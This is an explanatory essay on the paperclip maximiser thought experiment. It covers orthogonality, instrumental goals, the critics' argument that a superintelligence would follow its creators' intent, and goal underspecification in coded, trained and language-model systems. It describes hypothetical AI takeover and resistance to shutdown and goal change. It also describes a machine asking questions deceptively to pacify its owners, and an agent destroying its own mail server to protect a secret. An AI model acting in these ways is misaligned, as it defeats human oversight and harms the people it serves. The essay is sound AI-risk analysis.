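# Would a superintelligence told to maximise paperclips consult its creators' intentions?

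## What is being asked, and what is a paperclip maximiser?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible becomes far more intelligent than any human. It then turns the Earth, its people and a growing part of outer space into paperclips and paperclip factories. Nobody in the story means any harm, and the machine never malfunctions. Writers on AI risk have used the example since 2003, mostly to argue that great intelligence does not guarantee good aims.

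Many people think that a machine clever enough to conquer the world could surely tell that nobody wanted it to. Some critics go further and argue that such a machine would look into what its creators meant and so never do the damage. This report asks whether those critics are right. Two different stories are called "paperclip maximiser", and the question makes sense for only one of them.

### How the story goes

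Suppose a company that makes office supplies tells the AI running its production to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most kinds of intellectual work at about human level, so it could also keep the company's accounts, negotiate with the steel supplier and redesign the wire-bending machines. Nothing looks wrong at this stage. In an older version of the wiki entry on the subject at LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the machine collects paperclips, earns money to buy more, or begins to manufacture its own.

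LessWrong's current entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, describes an AGI that raises its own intelligence because a smarter machine can make more paperclips. It uses each gain to make further gains until it becomes a superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was smart only at chess. Bostrom's list of fields includes social skills, so a machine that could not understand what people mean would not meet the definition.

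A superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible needs matter and energy. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that people might threaten such a machine or its goal, for instance by switching it off, and that their bodies are physical material it could use for something else. Making paperclips is the machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, as a person might pursue happiness. Getting rid of people would be an instrumental goal, pursued only as a means to making paperclips and not out of hatred.

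Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: staying in operation, getting smarter, improving its technology, acquiring resources and keeping its final goal unchanged. A paperclip maximiser that let its owners change its goal could expect fewer paperclips to result, so its present goal gives it reason to resist.

Why doesn't it stop at some very large number? Because of its utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent acts to make as high as it can. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, supplies one: utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. For *n* paperclips that comes to

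U = c × (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

where t₁ is the number of seconds the first paperclip lasts, t₂ the number for the next, and so on, and c is a positive constant. A hundred paperclips that last a year score the same as one that lasts a hundred years. The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first, so no quantity is ever enough. The formula also has no term for human beings, or for what the programmers had in mind when they typed it.

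A modest target would not automatically fix this. Bostrom considers a machine whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop as long as checking sacrifices nothing it cares about and no other action has a higher expected score.

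### Intelligence and goals

The LessWrong entry concedes that covering a planet in paperclips looks more like super-stupidity than superintelligence. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls the two "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The same brilliant planner could devote itself to making paperclips, calculating the decimals of pi, or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

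Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom or decent values. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom leaves that question open, because the man could still be a superb planner. He answers believers in objective morality in much the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine might lack whatever faculty it takes to be moved by them and still plan better than anyone alive.

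Yudkowsky defends the thesis with a story in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). A visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would get very good at making paperclips. They would keep growing food and doing science, since starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips, and they would defend themselves against anyone who tried to interfere. Making paperclips can therefore be an intelligent activity. The people in the story do it for pay, whereas the machine would do it for its own sake, and here Yudkowsky points to how little such a machine needs. It has to work out how many paperclips would result from a given policy, find a policy that leads to a very large number, and carry it out. The first two tasks are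 questions of fact, which the machine can answer without considering what it ought to do.

Bostrom's thesis is about which machines could exist. He accepts some weak limits, since a very simple system may lack the memory for very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay clever for long. He adds that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build. Nothing in the thesis implies that a machine that people ask for paperclips will value them above everything else. Yudkowsky also has a reservation. He thinks that what humans would report as their values can change as they get smarter, and that a paperclip maximiser is not an agent of that kind. The thesis therefore removes one reason for confidence, the hope that a sufficiently clever machine is bound to be good, but leaves open what a clever machine would do with an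 instruction.

### Two stories under one name

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom first uses paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have. Later he imagines that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system and end up with a paperclip maker, which transforms the Earth and then parts of space. He doesn't mention a company that orders paperclips, and he doesn't say what the mistake was. It could equally be a badly worded goal or a bug.

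Yudkowsky believes that he came up with the example, and he calls the factory story a distortion of it. In the MIRI transcript he describes his original worry as a "randomly rolled utility function" that happens to score highest on a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. Nobody in his version asks for paperclips. The researchers try to give the machine a sensible goal but lack the technique to instil it, so the machine ends up with a goal that nobody chose. Paperclips stand for anything that would be worthless even to someone with a very broad idea of what is worth having. He thinks that nobody capable of building such a machine, at Google or elsewhere, would be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips.

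The LessWrong entry now calls the paperclip maximiser a "squiggle maximizer", after the molecular squiggles it would make. The entry describes the difference in terms of alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to. Outer alignment fails when people give the machine the wrong goal, and inner alignment fails when its internal processes settle on a different goal from the one they gave it.

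It is unclear who came up with the paperclip maximiser first. Successive edits at LessWrong have credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then a mailing-list post by Yudkowsky. The earliest known post dates from March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper, and it mentions a machine devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips only in passing. The claim that Yudkowsky meant squiggles all along therefore rests mostly on what he said later. The origin matters little here, because both stories are worth thinking about whoever told them first.

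Only the instruction story gives the machine something to interpret. When a company says "make as many paperclips as possible", it means something by those words, and the machine could read them in two ways. The literal reading fits the words or code of the goal and ignores what its creators wanted, which here means turning all available matter into paperclips. The intended reading is the one the creators had in mind or would accept if asked, such as making as many paperclips as the company can sell, out of wire it has paid for, without hurting anyone. A machine that consulted its creators could find out which of the two they meant.

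In the squiggle case, researchers set out to build a machine that cures diseases, but training leaves it with a utility function that peaks at a particular molecular shape. If the machine asked what they had in mind, they would tell it about diseases. They never mentioned squiggles, so it has no intended meaning of "squiggle" to discover. It would learn only that its creators had wanted a different machine. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's main worry could therefore accept everything the critics say about instructions and be no less worried.

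The instruction story is a misunderstanding, but it raises a real problem, because people do state important goals in loose words. In the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip example, Bostrom suggests that designers need not always spell a goal out in full detail, since they could enlist the superintelligence to help determine "the real intention of our request". He presents this as something for people to arrange. He also warns that they must still take care over the top-level goal, because a superintelligence may be able to defeat any attempt to stop it from carrying that goal out.

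### Knowing, acting and asking

The question of whether the machine would consult its creators' intentions combines three questions: whether it would know what they meant, whether it would act on that knowledge, and whether it would ask them.

Knowing what its creators intended looks like the easy part for a superintelligence, which is by definition better than people at nearly everything, including understanding other people. Even a machine that cared only about paperclips would have a use for this skill. Its creators might try to switch it off, and knowing what they had hoped for and how far the results had disappointed them would help it predict when.

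A machine that knows what its creators intended may still not act on it. A swindler, for example, knows exactly what his victim takes the contract to mean, and uses that knowledge to place the loophole. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky makes the same point about morality, that a machine could know everything about what is good and go on making paperclips. If he is right, it is hard to see why knowledge of a company's wishes should be any different, unless something in the machine's goal connects those wishes to what it does. An employee usually has such a connection because she likes her boss, needs the salary, or would be embarrassed to make far more paperclips than the company wanted. Whether a machine has one depends on how people built it.

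Whether a machine asks about its creators' intentions doesn't show whether it knows them or will follow them, so it doesn't show whether the machine is safe. An experienced butler serves the tea his employer wants without asking because he already knows, and a machine that had read all of the company's emails might likewise not need to ask. A machine might also ask with no intention of obeying. A paperclip maximiser that was unsure how much its owners would tolerate could learn a lot by politely asking for clarification, then use the answer to keep them calm while it built more factories.

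A superintelligence could therefore understand its creators perfectly and still not spare them. What it does with that understanding depends on its goal, and whether the goal reflects their wishes may depend on how they specified it. If the programmers typed in a formula like the one above, the goal doesn't include their wishes. If they gave the machine an English sentence to interpret, or trained it on examples of what they liked, their wishes may influence the goal.

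## What is the argument that it would consult its creators?

Suppose the office-supply company types in no formula and simply gives its machine the English words "maximise paperclips". The machine has to get from that sentence to a plan, and several critics think that this is where the paperclip story goes wrong. None of them sets the case out in quite this form, but at its strongest it has five premises and a conclusion:

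1. To act on "maximise paperclips", a system must know what the words mean.
2. The words leave a lot open.
3. A superintelligence finds the best-supported answer to any question it has to answer.
4. What the creators wanted is a fact about the physical world, so a superintelligence can discover it.
5. That fact is the best evidence of what the goal means.
6. Therefore the superintelligence adopts the intended reading.

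This argument does not require the machine to be kind. A removal firm told to take everything out of a flat will take the sofa but leave the radiators and a visiting neighbour. The movers may not care about the neighbour, but they know what a customer means by "everything". A critic can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis, grant that the machine wants only paperclips, and still expect it to leave people alone. On this view, "maximise paperclips" means something like "fill as many boxes as the shops will buy", and a machine with that goal has no reason to use people's atoms as raw material.

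The machine doesn't have to ask anybody, because it could infer the company's wishes from the order book, the size of the warehouse and the brains of the managers. For the argument to work, the machine only has to treat what it learns about those wishes, however it learns it, as settling what its goal is.

### How much the words leave open

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the goal "maximise paperclips" is "radically underspecified", meaning that its wording leaves open which of several outcomes would fulfil it. It is unclear whether staples or C-clamps count as paperclips. It is also unclear whether a clip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long and could never hold a sheet of paper, if it is so flimsy that it would snap when used, or if it exists only in a computer simulation.

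Petersen's most important question is whether something still counts as a paperclip if nobody can ever use it, because how the machine settles this could determine whether the world ends. If it turned all the paper and all the people into clips, the clips might look exactly like ordinary ones but would have no possible use. If those count, the machine is as dangerous as the story makes it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine needs to keep some paper and somebody to clip it, and Petersen concludes that it would be "considerably less threatening".

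The company could settle some of these points in advance, but many would remain. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more like it doesn't help much, since the machine would still have to know which similarities matter. A new clip could resemble the sample in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface. The formula in the LessWrong entry has the same gap, because it assumes the machine can tell what a paperclip is.

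Petersen infers that a superintelligence with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what the goal is, which he finds puzzling. If the machine revises its paperclip goal for a reason, the reason must come from some further standard that the goal failed to meet, and that standard then seems to have been the real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. He calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot change what we want unless we already have some other goal in the background. Yet people do seem to learn new final goals. When Scrooge comes to value company over money, we think he has changed what he fundamentally cares about and is better for it.

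Petersen's solution is coherence, which means fitting beliefs and goals together while treating all of them as open to revision. If a goal both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, part of it has to change. If a machine learns that a certain material doesn't exist, it has to stop aiming to make paperclips from it. So facts about the world can shape a goal as well as how the machine pursues it. Petersen uses this idea to argue that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom suggests.

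This supports the critics' claim that the question is open, but it doesn't quite show that the machine would settle it as its creators intended. In coherence reasoning, no special group of thoughts overrides all the others. The creators' wishes could be one more piece of relevant information, and some other consideration might outweigh them. The argument still needs a reason why those wishes should count for more than anything else the machine knows.

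### Kruel and the drive to act correctly

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, came closest to stating the whole argument. Commenting on a draft essay about AI risk by Kaj Sotala, he listed objections that "certain people might raise". He said he wanted to help Sotala improve a document meant to win over critics, and was not trolling. When Sotala replied, Kruel argued back, but said he was now playing a slightly dull-witted reader who needed everything spelled out. It would be unfair to treat the result as his considered opinion, though he argued it with some energy and other people hold the view in earnest.

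The objection starts from the claim that the most basic drive of any highly efficient AGI is to act correctly. Kruel's critic accuses Sotala of assuming a peculiar design, in which programmers write down a rigid utility function and the machine satisfies it exactly as written. The critic asks why a superintelligence would be unable to work out what we meant if its whole utility function were instead the English sentence "Make people happy." The critic finds it strange that such an enormously intelligent machine could not tell relevant from irrelevant information about its own goal.

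To show that the task isn't so hard, Kruel pointed to software that people were already using. Someone who asks Google Maps for the way to McDonald's gets directions to a restaurant, although the program has no concept of a hamburger. IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, gave correct answers without, in his view, even a shallow grasp of the concepts involved. He thought that if programs that understand so little can do what people intend, it would be very odd for a superintelligence to fail. Another commenter replied that Google Maps goes wrong in some highly inconvenient cases and that many of Watson's answers were bizarre. Even if both programs had worked better, they would only support the claim that machines can work out what people mean. Engineers built both to give customers what they want, so they are weak evidence about a machine whose goal might be something else.

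Sotala answered that an AGI is its programming, rather than something that interprets it. He compared this to how we get hungry without first asking what hunger evolved for. Kruel's critic rejected the comparison, arguing that an AGI is more like a believer trying to work out how to live by God's law. Such a believer does care what God meant. Anyone who wants to understand hunger has to look at natural selection, because hunger came from it. By the same reasoning, a machine that wants to understand its own drives would look at human volition, meaning what its makers wanted.

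People resist having their goals rewritten by others, but on this view an AGI wouldn't unless somebody gave it that resistance. It mostly wants to be correct. If its goal is to make humans happy, it wants to do so in the most correct sense, not the most literal one, and a machine that didn't care about being correct would never have become superhuman. A machine certainly needs correct beliefs to become powerful, but Kruel's critic assumes that the same drive would also make it want the correct version of its goal.

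In a separate exchange, Kruel discussed the drives to improve itself, protect itself and gather resources that an AI is supposed to acquire in the doomsday stories. He thought these would be as hard to get right as any other goal. The builders would have to define success correctly for every activity needed to overpower humanity, yet fail to define it for the one task they had set the machine. He compared this to a self-driving car that is superb at surviving crashes but runs over as many people as possible. He also doubted that a goal too vague to tell success from failure could guide a machine at all.

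### Loosemore and the machine that contradicts itself

Richard Loosemore's version is about happiness instead of paperclips. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues against this scenario and similar ones, including an example from MIRI in which a superintelligence rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He notes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this as the way to universal happiness, yet MIRI's example attributes the plan to a superintelligence.

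The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learned to recognise human happiness from pictures of smiling faces. Its network might class microscopic smileys with real smiles, and the machine would then fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard replied that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

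So far this is the same complaint as Kruel's, that a brilliant machine wouldn't be so stupid. Loosemore then makes a more ambitious charge, that the machine in these stories is logically incoherent. He says the stories assume what he calls the doctrine of logical infallibility. A machine built on this doctrine can attach probabilities to its conclusions, but it treats each conclusion as final once reached. Even when faced with evidence that a conclusion is unsound, it cannot consider that its own reasoning may be wrong.

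A superintelligence would know better than anyone that its reasoning can fail, and Loosemore lists some of the reasons:

- Many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundary in the world. His example is "infelicity", since nobody can point to an instance and be sure that it is a true one.
- New information can overturn what it now takes to be true.
- The probabilities it uses are subject to errors that it can't avoid.
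- Changes to its reasoning engine may affect its conclusions in unexpected ways.
- It has limited resources and has to cut its searches short, and a conclusion can depend on exactly where it stops.

The machine therefore knows that it is fallible but has to behave as if it were not. Loosemore calls this the heart of his argument in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version he posted on LessWrong. He asks how a machine can be superintelligent and also ignore a gigantic inconsistency in its own reasoning.

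Loosemore imagines the programmers confronting the machine. They remind it that its reasoning engine can make mistakes, that a design error which sets it against their intentions would be one of them, and that the dopamine plan clearly results from such an error. The disaster only goes ahead if the machine answers that it doesn't care. Loosemore takes that answer to express the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the machine's belief that any conclusion it reaches is correct. A reply on LessWrong under the heading *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* objects that Yudkowsky doesn't assume this, because his machine would understand the protests but have no goal of doing what the programmers want. "I don't care" can express either certainty or indifference, and Loosemore's charge of incoherence depends on it expressing certainty.

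Loosemore insists that he isn't assuming the machine has human values. Whatever its values, he says, it is inconsistent if it pursues a plan single-mindedly while knowing both that it makes reasoning errors and that overwhelming evidence marks this plan as one of them. That makes his argument harder to dismiss with the orthogonality thesis than a plain appeal to morality would be. It also means he has to count a goal that departs from the designers' intentions as an error in the machine's reasoning, not just as one the designers regret.

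He also argues from the machine's development. If it ignores an inconvenient truth about the dopamine drip, it has probably ignored others throughout its development, and then it is hard to see how it ever became superintelligent. In a remark that circulated on LessWrong, he said that a machine that couldn't tell maximising human pleasure from putting everyone on a drip would never become a threat, because it also wouldn't know that a million amps would fry its circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy.

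### Better designs and sanity checks

Loosemore blames the bad scenarios on an assumed AI design he calls Canonical Logical AI. In this design, each basic symbol stands for something definite in the world, and the machine combines symbols into statements that it treats as true to some degree. It stores its goals as such statements, breaks them down into subgoals, and picks whatever has the highest expected utility. One badly written goal statement can therefore control everything the machine does.

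Loosemore's alternative to the logical design is "swarm relaxation", in which a large number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy, as well as they can, many weak constraints at once. No single element decides the outcome. Loosemore expects such a machine's goals to work in the same way, so a plan to put people on drips would conflict with everything else it knows about people and what they like. He counts about seven billion swarm relaxation systems that have reached human level, all of them humans, and no logical systems that have.

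The joke is good, but it proves less than it seems to, because Loosemore's seven billion cases are all products of evolution. In the LessWrong version he concedes that nobody has built a general intelligence on the swarm plan either. He says the design has more in common with neural networks than with logic-based AI. Today's language models are neural networks, so they are closer to the design he favours than to the one he attacks, although nobody built them to his specification.

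The rest of Loosemore's case is about ordinary engineering. He points out that developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems, whereas the doomsday stories assume that a single number crossing a threshold would commit the machine for good. He proposes "checking code", a part of the program that compares what the machine plans to do with what the programmers say they intended. If the two don't match, the machine stops and asks the programmers. Of all the versions of the argument, this one comes closest to consulting the creators in the everyday sense.

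Yudkowsky agreed that such code would be an extremely good idea, but he thought it could fail. A machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check with the programmers before it acts would rewire them without first asking whether they minded. He thinks Yudkowsky has, without saying so, given the machine a rule that efficiency overrides everything else, including the instruction to check. In the longer version, he says that making efficiency a lower priority is a trivial change that would eliminate the scenario. The two seem to have different machines in mind. Loosemore's rule restricts which plans the machine may carry out, whereas Yudkowsky's machine aims to increase the programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring them does that. Loosemore also predicts that even a badly designed machine would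 notice the contradiction in its design and redesign itself.

### Pinker's popular version

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the argument to a much larger audience in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He calls scenarios involving paperclips, dopamine drips and a galaxy of smiley faces self-refuting. He says they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but causes havoc through an elementary misunderstanding.

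Pinker argues that working out what a speaker intends in context and choosing actions that balance conflicting goals are both part of being intelligent, not extra features that engineers might forget to add. On this view, a machine that responded to "maximise paperclips" by starting to turn the planet's crust into paperclips would lack the intelligence that was supposed to make it dangerous. He adds that engineers develop AI, like other technology, step by step, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety.

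Pinker's version is the easiest to grasp because it doesn't need Kruel's drive to act correctly or Loosemore's contradiction. But without them, he has less of an explanation for why a machine that understood a request would carry it out.

### Where the versions differ and what they rest on

Kruel, Pinker and Loosemore all think, for different reasons, that the paperclip story is inconsistent because its machine is clever enough to beat humanity but too stupid to follow an instruction. Kruel's objections and Pinker's definition are about competence, and they would be weakened if a machine could read an instruction correctly and then do something else. Loosemore's main argument is about coherence. It fails if a machine can admit that it makes mistakes, agree that its makers regret its goal, and keep pursuing it without contradicting itself.

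Loosemore and Pinker both make the engineering argument that competent builders would test the machine and make it check with them. This holds only if builders do so and the checks work, and it would apply just as well to a machine of modest ability, because it doesn't rely on superintelligence. Another version, from LessWrong, is that if the machine knows what you really mean, you can program it to make paperclips in the way you mean. That would give it an intention-dependent goal, one whose score depends on what the creators meant, so that learning their intention changes which act is best. But somebody has to give the machine that goal, whereas in the numbered argument a superintelligence was supposed to arrive at the intended reading on its own, starting from only a couple of words.

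Few people on either side deny two of the argument's premises, that the instruction leaves a lot open and that a superintelligence could find out what a company wanted from its paperclip machine. Yudkowsky's own story about the smiley faces doesn't depend on the machine being ignorant of what people meant.

The argument depends much more on its opening premise, that the goal is a piece of language the machine has to interpret before it can act. If the goal is already a working formula, as in the LessWrong entry, or a pattern that training has left in a network, the machine may never have to work out what its goal means. The argument also depends on the claim that the creators' wishes are the best evidence of that meaning. The machine could instead take the meaning of "paperclips" from a dictionary or from the program that scores its results, and either might give a different answer.

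The conclusion is that the machine "adopts" the intended reading, but the premises show at most that it would believe this reading to be the right one, not that it would act on it. Kruel's critic fills the gap with a drive to act correctly, Loosemore with the demands of consistency, and Pinker with a definition of intelligence that includes the right behaviour. Sotala and Rob Bensinger, another writer on LessWrong, attack this step from belief to action, and Bensinger replies that a machine could know what we meant and not care.

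## What does a system do with the parts of its goal left open?

The critics' machine must work out what a sentence means before it can act, but not every machine is given its goal as a sentence. People can give a system a goal by writing a formula, training a network with rewards, or typing an instruction to a language model. Each kind of system deals differently with cases nobody thought about in advance, such as staples and miniature clips.

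### A goal written as code

Suppose programmers write the goal by hand as a utility function. The machine predicts the outcome of each plan, and the function scores the prediction. The function includes a test for which objects count as paperclips. The test might be whether the object is a steel wire ten centimetres long and a millimetre thick, with three bends in the same direction.

This test answers Petersen's hard questions. A staple and a clip 20 nanometres long both fail because their wire is too short. An ordinary clip on a planet with no paper and no people passes, because the test has no condition about either. The machine gets an answer even if the programmers never considered such a planet. The word "paperclip" was vague when they used it in meetings, but that doesn't affect the machine, which applies only the test.

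The answer can be fixed and still be hard to work out. If the function counts all the clips that will exist in a billion years, the machine can't calculate the total and has to estimate it. It might do a great deal of research to improve the estimate, but that research would be about what number the function would return. The machine can choose a plan without working out what the programmers hoped that number would be.

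### A goal left behind by training

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers called weights. In reward training, the network tries something, a separate program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The network ends up with weights that did well in training, not a copy of the scoring program. Many different sets of weights might have done equally well.

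Imagine three paperclip detectors that give the right answer on every training picture. The paper detector responds to wire that can hold sheets together. The image detector responds to a pattern in the camera image. The shape detector responds to the familiar double loop at any size. All the pictures show ordinary clips lying on desks, so nobody could tell the detectors apart from their results. They come apart on new cases:

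| New case | Paper detector | Image detector | Shape detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly bent wire that holds paper | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph of a clip, held up to the camera | No | Yes | No |
| Clip a hundredth of the usual length | No | Yes, in close-up | Yes |

The miniature clip matters most if a detector supplies the score for a machine that makes paperclips. An ordinary clip might weigh one gram and be five centimetres long, with wire a millimetre thick. A clip with the same proportions but a hundredth of the length is also a hundredth as wide and a hundredth as thick, so it weighs a millionth as much, and a gram of steel makes a million of them. Each is half a millimetre long, and its wire is about a tenth as thick as a sheet of office paper, so it can't hold anything. The shape detector gives that gram of steel a score of a million, compared with one for the ordinary clip, while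 the paper detector gives it zero.

*But What If We Actually Want to Maximize Paperclips*, a LessWrong post that its author later called a joke, extends this reasoning to a paperclip made of wire one atom thick. Such a clip would stop being a paperclip as soon as one atom moved. That matters if the score also depends on how long each clip lasts, as in the formula given earlier. Even so, a million miniature clips would outscore one ordinary clip if each lasted more than a millionth as long. If the ordinary clip lasted a thousand years, each miniature one would need to last only about nine hours.

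The post also considers scoring clips by their size instead of their number. A machine might then make enormous ones, until gravity began to pull them out of shape. The post argues that these physical limits mean nobody can maximise paperclips, so the thought experiment fails. A commenter answered that maximising means going up to the limit, and that someone who knows the limits knows what the maximum looks like.

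All three detectors fit the pictures, so which one training produces depends on details such as the network's design, its starting weights and which pattern is easiest to learn. The designers could add pictures of miniature clips marked as wrong, but only if they thought of miniature clips first. After training, a network with the shape detector responds to the shape and doesn't treat the other two detectors as rival readings of its goal.

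A real network might contain parts of all three detectors, which give the same results for ordinary clips but different results for miniature ones. Its behaviour would then depend on how the parts combine. In a sophisticated system, combining them could involve something like deliberation, but training would also have produced whatever did the deliberating.

### An instruction in English

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In doing so, it learns a lot about paperclips and companies without having to make any paperclips. *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, an essay written when GPT-3 was the leading example, contrasts such systems with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which learned entirely by getting better at one specified task. The essay argues, with low confidence, that a system built to model the world may have no place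 to put a final goal.

The essay's example is the aim of always portraying humans favourably. Before training, GPT-3 had no concept of a human, so the programmers had nothing to attach the aim to. After training, it had 175 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody knew which to change. The essay suggests that people could apply only inexact "pressures", such as filtering out certain negative words, and that these would sometimes fail.

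The essay also gives a reason to doubt that training a system only to maximise paperclips would make it generally intelligent. Most things in the world, such as dogs, have so little to do with paperclips that the system might never learn about them. If that is right, systems built around a neat formula are not the ones most likely to become intelligent. This counts against the simplest version of the paperclip story, but it doesn't show what the likelier systems would do instead.

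Since GPT-3, developers have trained language models extensively to follow instructions, so a user can now type "maximise paperclips". This case fits the critics' argument best because the system receives an ambiguous sentence. It can list several meanings, compare them with the rest of the conversation and ask which one the user wants. If the user had already explained that the company had an order for 5,000 clips, that could settle which meaning was intended.

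But the sentence is an input, and something in the model has to determine what the model does with it. Training might have left the model with a tendency to do what the user means, to do what the words literally require, or to produce whatever a human judge would rate highly. Those three tendencies could lead to the same behaviour on nearly every request in training, just as the three detectors agreed on every picture. So although the English sentence is open to interpretation, the tendency that determines how the model interprets it is already in the weights. That tendency may not lead to a sensible choice. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret when milder options were available.

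### What "maximise" leaves open

Even a perfect definition of a paperclip would leave the other half of the instruction unsettled. Suppose the machine can make 1,000 clips for certain, or try a new process that has a 1% chance of making a million and otherwise makes none. The gamble produces an average of

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 clips.

A machine that maximises the expected number of clips, meaning the average weighted by probability, will therefore gamble, even though it will end up with nothing ninety-nine times out of a hundred. A machine that maximises the number it is most likely to end up with will take the 1,000.

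The programmers could also make the score the square root of the number of clips. More clips would always score higher than fewer, but each extra clip would add less than the one before. The certain 1,000 would then score about 31.6, and the gamble would have an expected score of

0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10.

This machine avoids risk. When there is no risk, all these machines would choose 2,000 clips over 1,000, so a manager who watched them only on days without risky choices would think they had the same goal.

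In ordinary English, any of them could count as maximising paperclips. Programmers who write a formula make the choice for the machine, possibly without noticing. A trained network has whatever attitude to risk its training produced. A language model might respond with a question to the user about the gamble, because the instruction doesn't cover it, or it might pick an answer itself.

### Kruel's dilemma

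Kruel thought gaps like these were a problem for the disaster story. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he points out that the instruction doesn't specify how quickly or economically the machine should make its paperclips, so taking over the universe is only one of countless ways to carry it out. The machine could even wait for paperclips to form by chance out of chaos, which he says wouldn't be irrational. He also argues that it wouldn't protect itself unless somebody had programmed it to care about being switched off.

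Together with his doubt that a vague goal could guide a machine at all, this amounts to an argument that neither a precise goal nor a vague one would lead to disaster. If the creators can specify a goal well enough for a machine to conquer the universe with it, they can also specify limits on time, space and energy, and they would hardly forget to. If they leave the goal vague, the machine can't pursue it effectively.

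Kruel's example of a precise goal is a machine that Apple builds to answer customers' questions. If someone asked it for 1 + 1, it wouldn't consume the universe checking whether arithmetic contains a hidden contradiction. Apple would want it to answer other customers too, and a good answer within a reasonable time would be enough. His example of a vague goal is asking a machine to create "qucks". Nobody knows what a quck is, and a machine that sets out to make qucks would need to know, whereas evolution produced cats without aiming at them.

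The Apple example is persuasive about what Apple would want, but it doesn't show that a precise goal must contain limits. The formula given earlier is precise once there is a test for paperclips, and it has no limits. It is precise even without a deadline, because it then counts paperclips at every date. A company might well add a deadline and an energy budget, but because it foresaw the need for them, not because the formula wouldn't work without them.

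Kruel also seems to assume that the creators would have to define every skill the machine needs for a takeover. They might only need to build a machine that tries things, learns which of them work and uses what it has learned to make paperclips. That could be extremely hard, and Kruel can reasonably doubt that anyone will do it soon. But if the creators managed it, that wouldn't mean they had worked out where their paperclip goal should stop.

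Kruel's example of waiting for paperclips to appear by chance depends on how the goal is scored. If more clips mean a higher score, a machine with a supply of wire can expect to make far more clips by bending it than by waiting. Waiting would be just as good only under a different goal, such as one satisfied if a single paperclip ever exists in an endless future. Self-protection also depends on the score. If the score is a simple count of clips, the machine has the reason Bostrom described to avoid being switched off. Kruel is right that programmers could write a goal that gives it no such reason, but they would have to do so deliberately.

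As for the vague half of the dilemma, "make paperclips" gives a machine much more to act on than "make qucks" does. The paper detector and the shape detector disagree about miniature clips, but a machine that hadn't decided between them could still see that it needed steel and electricity. One commenter on the LessWrong joke post compared this to Napoleon's attempt to conquer Europe. Nobody had completely defined "Europe", but his army still took people's food.

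The details can still matter a great deal, as with Petersen's question about clips that nobody can use. Vagueness in the instruction could make the difference between a disaster and a large but harmless paperclip business, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will be unable to act.

### Bensinger's answer

Bensinger's more radical reply to Kruel was that he didn't know what a vague or incoherent goal was supposed to be, because a system's goals are simply the outcomes it tends to produce. Another participant suggested the example of painting everything red and painting everything blue. Bensinger answered that this isn't a goal, since nothing could bring it about. If a robot given that instruction painted the house red on Mondays and blue on Tuesdays, its goal in Bensinger's sense would be a house that keeps changing colour.

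A running paperclip maximiser must therefore have some policy on staples. It will count them as paperclips, ignore them, or perhaps shut down when it sees one. A commenter on the joke post makes the same point about an autopilot, which does the task its designers built into it without having to work out whether the "optimal flight path" is the fastest or the one that uses the least fuel.
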